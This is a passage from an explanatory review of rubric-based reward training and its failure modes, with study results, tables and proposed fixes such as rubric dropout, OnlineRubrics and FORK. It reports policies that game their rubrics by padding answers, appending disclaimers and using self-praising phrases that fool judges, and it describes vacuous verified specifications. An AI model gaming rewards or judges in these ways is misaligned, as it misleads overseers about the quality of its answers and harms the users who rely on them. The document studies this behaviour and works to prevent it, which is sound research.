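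Language models have greatly reduced the work such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs show that each of 239 small test programs built from the libraries exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

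The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and it applies only to those programs running on a single thread. It also doesn't cover most of what the libraries are meant to do, such as return correct results, since a median function that returned 0 for every list would never crash.

When a model writes the specification as well as the program, the specification can be nearly empty. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published system that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the solutions to a set of short programming tasks. But 94.7% of the accepted programs did not state what the result should be, so for those programs the checker had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish.

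Their own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but 11.5% of its verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% did on another. In any given case, either the specification or the tests could be wrong. Vempaty and colleagues recommend running a specification on correct and incorrect results to see whether it distinguishes them, the same idea as Tao and colleagues' reward for tests.

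### Where review is still needed

Tests work well for behavior that someone can state in advance, such as the right output for a given input, a bug that must not return, or a time limit. For a few properties, proofs can cover all inputs. The absence of crashes is a natural property to prove because it means the same thing in every program. A program can also easily check for formatting violations and type errors.

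Rules that nobody wrote down are harder to test. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks implicit rules for how it should work, for example by letting one customer see another's orders. These bugs rarely cause the crashes that automated tools look for, so someone has to work out the rule before a test can check it. A reviewer, human or model, also has to judge whether a fix addresses the cause of a problem, whether the next developer will understand it, and whether the documentation is accurate.

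In METR's first study, such faults were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed. This is weak evidence, from only 15 pull requests, but it suggests that test results are a poor guide to these qualities, so selecting code by its tests would not make them much better or worse. Training could still make them worse if it leads the policy to write careless code that passes more often. A developer can check for this by having maintainers review samples of passing code from before and after training, without telling them which is which.

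## Finding and repairing what the criteria leave out

A maintainer can reject a patch that passes every test, and a reader who hasn't seen the rubric can reject an answer that meets most of its criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared weak and strong verifiers on medical and scientific answers, and also had the answers judged without the rubric, which is called *rubric-free evaluation*. A strong verifier prevented most false credits, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubrics did not check.

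### The same judges, with and without the rubric

The researchers compared a model trained with their strong verifier to the same model before training, using answers to 500 medical prompts. Their reference panel of three frontier models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it. It picked a winner both times on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these (70%) it preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it. Because the same panel judged both times, a weak verifier can't explain the reversal.

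The judges also rated every answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities, without using the rubric. The last column gives the change when the same two models answered HealthBench prompts.

| Quality | Untrained model | Change after training | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
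| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges rated the trained model higher for completeness but lower for correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. Replacing the weak verifier with a strong one reduced the drop in overall rating from 2.26 points to about one point in medicine, and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even the science model trained with the strong verifier won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when they were judged without a rubric.

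The judges' instructions probably made the reversal larger. Judges were to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer, and to base the correctness rating on the number of false claims, with a 5 for one or two errors and a 3 for three or four. Suppose one claim in ten is false in both models' answers. An answer with 10 claims would have one error and get a 5. The trained model's answers were 2.8 times as long, so a typical one would have 28 claims and about three errors, and would get a 3 despite the same error rate. Counting errors this way is defensible in medicine, where a patient may act on any of the claims, but judges with other instructions might have rated the longer answers higher. No person compared the two models' answers, and the study's medical and science experts graded only single criteria.

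### Rubrics that mostly reward inclusion

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics are lopsided. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from the medical prompts by what each one checks. *Presence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by including something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Specific statements accounted for 49.4%, and lists of items, style, and safety disclaimers made up most of the rest. *Absence-based* criteria, which an answer meets by avoiding something, carried 8.6%, and the remaining criteria fit neither group. Presence-based criteria are easier to write because an author can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it might mislead or ramble.

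During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which are easy to append to any answer, rose the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. With these weights, the policy's gain on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points out of 100 to its score. Violating every absence-based criterion would have subtracted only 4.4 points, so the score would still have risen by 9.

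This is a plausible cause, but the evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. For each prompt, they measured how far answers from eight checkpoints departed from that prompt's average. Answers that met more presence-based criteria also tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). This method controls for differences in difficulty between prompts but not for time, and any two things that both increase during training will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation with presence-based criteria, which suggests that the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

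The milder decline on HealthBench doesn't settle the question either. Absence-based criteria carry 22.5% of the weight there, and the researchers consider the smaller effects consistent with that better balance. But the policy never trained on HealthBench's criteria, so their balance can't explain why its answers declined less. The prompts are a more likely reason. A proper test would be to train the same policy on rubrics with different shares of absence-based weight. In the controls in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the same criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which suggests a second cause.

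### Checking for neglect

A developer can look for neglected qualities by saving the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts before training and at regular checkpoints. The checks below are ordered from cheapest to most expensive, and each misses some problems.

One easy check is to count the characters in each answer. In the medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and in the science run from Yang and colleagues' *Rubric Dropout*, every late answer hit the length limit. Rapid growth is a reason to look closer, but it isn't a fault in itself, and answers can get worse without getting longer. A language model can also extract the factual claims from each answer and check them. The developer should track both the number of false claims and their share of all claims, since the number can rise while the share stays flat. This check misses true but irrelevant material,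 advice the answer should have included, and any false claim that the checking model marks as true.

The next check is to score the answers on criteria that were never part of the reward. Its value depends on which criteria the developer holds out. If nine-tenths of a rubric's criteria are presence-based, about nine-tenths of a random sample will be too, and criteria from another author can have the same gap. Under the strong verifier, the medical policy's HealthBench score rose by about ten points, although judges without the rubric rated its answers to HealthBench prompts slightly worse than before. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did find a large decline on the same benchmark's physician-consensus criteria, probably because they ask whether the answer gets the main decision right. The choice of judge also matters. Of the consensus criteria that a judge from another model family marked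 as failed, a judge from the training judge's family passed about a quarter before that training and nearly half by the end.

Comparing answers without a rubric can detect a decline that no criterion covers. Judges should see each pair of answers in both orders, with and without the rubric. If the trained model wins only with the rubric, the criteria probably leave something out. Running 500 prompts past three judges in both orders takes 3,000 calls. If each call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500, that costs about $50 at Claude Sonnet's prices, or about $100 to run the comparison both with and without the rubric. The overall verdict doesn't identify the missing quality, though, and judges without a rubric have biases of their own. Some favor long answers, while Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions pushed judges away from them. Two judges can also disagree almost completely, as they did about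 the science answers in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The comparison is therefore worth repeating with a second set of instructions, such as a bare question about which answer would help the user more.

People should also read some of the answers, ideally people who know the subject, because other readers can miss a dangerous error, as with the headache question. They are most useful on pairs where the judges changed their preference once the rubric was removed, because something the rubric omits probably decided those cases. A small sample won't rule out rare harms. If an expert finds no dangerous advice in 100 answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

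### Criteria for what an answer should avoid

Once a check has found a failure, the obvious repair is to write a criterion against it. For the medical policy, this might be "does not list treatments that are irrelevant to the question". Under a weighted sum, the criterion's weight must exceed what the policy gains by violating it. Alternatively, a violation can cancel other credit. *V-Rubrics* (2026), a method for training models to answer questions about images, removes the credit for the final answer and for all the presence-based criteria when a violation of a "pitfall" criterion is confirmed.

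The measured benefits of absence-based criteria are modest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a strict form of them, failure clauses that void a whole group of criteria. Appropriateness was 36.8 with these clauses and 34.5 without them, a difference that chance variation between training runs could explain. Absence-based criteria can also do harm when they apply too widely, as with the image generator that learned to leave out pleasant backgrounds.

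Most such criteria catch only failures that somebody has already seen. A general criterion, such as "contains no medically incorrect statements", can catch errors that nobody predicted, but only if the verifier can spot them. In the medical run, credit for criteria of this kind rose from 36.2% to 39.1%, while the rubric-free ratings for factual correctness fell. A judge checking 26 criteria in one call may look for errors less carefully than a judge told to count them.

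### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues leave the rubric unchanged but ignore a random share of its criteria for each prompt at each training step, keeping at least three. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them fairly. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

Randomly dropping criteria is meant to make shortcuts less reliable. If a rubric has a criterion for good organization, a policy can satisfy it on every prompt by opening with a bulleted summary. With 50% dropout, that summary earns credit only about half the time, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well on almost any subset of the criteria. But if two criteria reward the same thing in different words, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. *Block dropout* therefore groups criteria with similar wording and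 drops each group as a unit.

The researchers trained policies on medical and science rubrics. A judge stronger than the one used in training graded them on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA, using those benchmarks' own criteria. The scores below are averages over training steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size and field | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
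| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout mostly slows the decline after a policy's best checkpoint. At its best checkpoint, the largest medical policy scored 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with 50% dropout, so dropout adds little if training stops there. Dropping 60% of the criteria lowered the later average to 27.7, slightly worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most instead lowered it to 27.0.

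Nearly every figure comes from a single run, and the one setting the researchers repeated gives reason for caution. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which eliminates its advantage. The paper also reports that block dropout beat ordinary dropout by 2.8 points in this setting, but this compares only the later run of each kind. Averaged over both runs, the lead is about 0.9 points. The science gains at the largest model size are big enough to be more convincing.

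Dropping criteria at random can't protect a quality that no criterion mentions. Yang and colleagues show that, before GRPO rescales the rewards, this dropout leaves each answer's expected advantage the same except for a constant factor, so on average the policy has the same incentives as before. The evaluation would not have revealed a decline in a quality the rubric omits, because the stronger judge also graded with rubrics.

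### Revising the rubric during training

Another method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as the policy changes (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025, *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*). For each prompt, the system pairs eight answers from the current policy with eight from a *control* model, which is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step. A language model lists the differences in each pair that the rubric doesn't cover and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. The system then removes duplicates and adds the remaining criteria, about eight, to the original ones for that update.

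In one of their examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives credit for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention this, but one adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds a true but useless remark about solubility. The rubric scores them equally, but comparing the two answers can turn the difference into a new criterion. The method can also catch tricks nobody predicted. In earlier work by another team, a policy learned to praise itself with phrases such as "the following advice is the most relevant", which fooled the judge.

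Rezaei and colleagues support the idea with a short proof. They assume that true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of them missing from the rubric. The gap between the update the rubric produces and the ideal update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. If that total is 4, adding a missing criterion with a weight of 1 to the rubric lowers this limit by a quarter. But the proof limits only how large the error can be, and doesn't show whether a language model will find the right criteria.

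In tests with a 7-billion-parameter policy, OnlineRubrics did up to 8% better than the original human-written rubrics alone. The tests included AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where judges compare whole answers, so the gains go beyond satisfying more criteria. OnlineRubrics can therefore add criteria for qualities that nobody had named, provided that the two answers differ in those qualities and the model detects the difference. A fault that both answers share produces no criterion. This is a particular risk when the control is the previous step's policy, which will have most of the same faults, although that version did about as well as the one using the starting model.

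OnlineRubrics may also leave the original imbalance in place. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that policies met fewer absence-based criteria after training than before, whether they were trained with OnlineRubrics or the standard rubric reward. The new criteria still go into a weighted sum, where including more material usually raises the score.

*DR Tulu* (2025) applies a similar idea to deep research, where a model has to support its claims with retrieved passages. As Ryu and colleagues describe it, the rubric draws on search results and gains criteria over time, both for useful content that turns up and for bad behavior in the policy's answers. Searching can reveal a relevant fact that neither of two answers mentions, which gives DR Tulu a source of criteria that OnlineRubrics lacks.

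*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) rewords criteria without changing their meaning, to stop judges from giving credit for things an answer never did. For example, a criterion that an answer "considers the patient's location" might be reworded to say that it asks for the location. Fan and Yoon deleted the required content from 1,000 answers that had earned credit for it, and GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. MetaRubric accepts a rewording only if it improves agreement with a panel of reference judges and a separate review confirms that the requirement hasn't changed. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often.

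With three policies, MetaRubric scored 2.5 to 3.2 points higher on HealthBench-Hard's accuracy measure than training with a fixed rubric. On PubMedQA, whose yes, no or maybe answers can be graded without a rubric, it gained 6.0 to 20.4 points. Each result comes from one run. The revised rubrics don't seem to be better in themselves. When Fan and Yoon trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter policy on the final rubric, it scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 13.0 for the full method and 10.6 for ordinary training with a fixed rubric. They suggest the order of the revisions matters, because each one responds to the errors the policy is making at the time. Since revisions must preserve the original requirements, this part of the method can't add a quality that the rubric lacked.

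### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps before the policy can exploit them. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as an attacker that writes a bad answer that passes every criterion. If a rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, the attacker can write that Paris is the capital and lies in Asia. A quality judge confirms that the flaw is real and serious, and a repair step changes the rubric so that the answer fails. A reviewer then checks that the other valid criteria are still in place. The cycle stops after seven rounds, or sooner if three in a row bring no change.

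The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The repaired rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines criteria by comparing strong answers. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws instead of writing out bad answers. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement came mainly from better criteria rather than longer lists.

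They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 28.9 before training, 31.9 with the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics and 33.6 with the repaired ones. Without the correction, the *Chasing the Tail* rubrics scored slightly higher, which suggests that the repaired rubrics encouraged less padding. With a stronger 4-billion-parameter policy, the repaired rubrics beat the best alternative by only 0.3 points on the corrected score.

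This method can discover failures that no one had listed, but only those that the attacker produces and the quality judge detects. In the main experiments, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, filled every role except verifier, so a flaw it can't detect would remain after all seven rounds. The attacks also stop when training starts. A policy that writes millions of answers may find gaps in the criteria that seven attempts per prompt missed, and the developer would still need the checks above to notice them.

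### Keeping an overall score beside the rubric

An overall judgment can reward a quality that nobody has named. Several methods described earlier partly rely on this, including the general requirement that Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist and the combination of preference and checklist rewards for images.

MetaRubric includes a version of this idea. A judge rates each answer's relevance, coherence and concision from 0 to 1, and the lowest of the three becomes Q. The rubric reward is multiplied by (1 + Q) / 2. A padded answer with a rubric reward of 0.9 and a Q of 0.2 gets 0.54, while a focused answer with a rubric reward of 0.6 and a Q of 0.9 gets 0.57. Even the worst answer keeps half of its rubric reward, so a large enough lead on the criteria can still make up for bad writing. Fan and Yoon kept this factor in all their ablation experiments, so its contribution is unknown.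 It will also miss faults outside the three rated qualities, such as a cold tone.

A truly overall score has no such limit, but it needs a lot of weight. In Mahmoud and colleagues' results, training raised the medical policy's rubric score by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lowered its overall rating by 1.02 points on a seven-point scale, or 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. In a weighted average of the two, the trained policy would have scored below the untrained one only if the overall rating had at least 44% of the weight. A weight of 10% would have made almost no difference. A policy trained on the combined score would have developed differently, so these figures are a rough guide to the weight needed, not a prediction.

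The overall score also brings back the judge's biases, which rubrics were meant to reduce. Using different judges for the reward and the rubric-free check is safer, because a policy that has learned to score well with one judge will get higher scores from that judge than it deserves.

### A head-to-head test

Ryu and colleagues compared several of these repairs using the same 7-billion-parameter policy, training data and grading model. They tested the standard rubric reward, OnlineRubrics, two general criteria added to every rubric (necessity and factual correctness), extra weight on absence-based criteria, and a holistic reward. The holistic reward came from a judge that compared each answer with one from the untrained model and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

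Their own method, FORK, treats the usual rubric score as *recall*, the share of the desired content that an answer includes, and adds a measure of *precision*. A language model splits the answer into sentences and decides which of them address each criterion. Every criterion has one point of credit to divide equally among those sentences, so three sentences that repeat the same advice get a third of a point each. A sentence counts toward precision if it earns enough credit and is also factually correct. With equal emphasis on both measures, the reward is

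2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose one answer meets 90% of the criteria by weight in 20 sentences, but only 6 are both necessary and correct. Its precision is 0.3 and its reward is 0.45. A shorter answer that meets 75% of the criteria by weight in 8 sentences, with 6 both necessary and correct, has a precision and a reward of 0.75. The standard reward would rank the longer answer first.

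On medical prompts, the policy trained with the standard reward won 10.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model, and the policy trained with FORK won 68.0%. On HealthBench, the figures were 22.1% and 74.1%. The FORK policy's answers covered about as much of the rubrics as the standard policy's answers did, and were less than half as long. None of the other repairs beat FORK on both rubric coverage and overall quality. FORK also improved performance on both presence-based and absence-based criteria.

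The comparison probably overstates FORK's improvement. GPT-5.4 judged the answers using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, which penalize padding and false claims, the same two faults that FORK's reward penalizes. Ryu and colleagues report that judges with other instructions still preferred the FORK policy to the untrained model, so the improvement is real, but its size depends on the judges' instructions. The result does show that a developer who knows padding and errors are the problem can reduce both without giving up coverage.

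FORK checks every sentence for errors, so it can penalize a false statement that nobody predicted. But it uses the rubric to determine whether a sentence is necessary. If the headache rubric doesn't mention liver disease, a warning that people with liver disease may need a lower dose earns no credit, counts as unnecessary and lowers the reward. Under the standard reward, the policy could have included that warning without penalty. FORK therefore needs a more complete rubric than the standard reward does, because it discourages any useful content that the rubric's author forgot.
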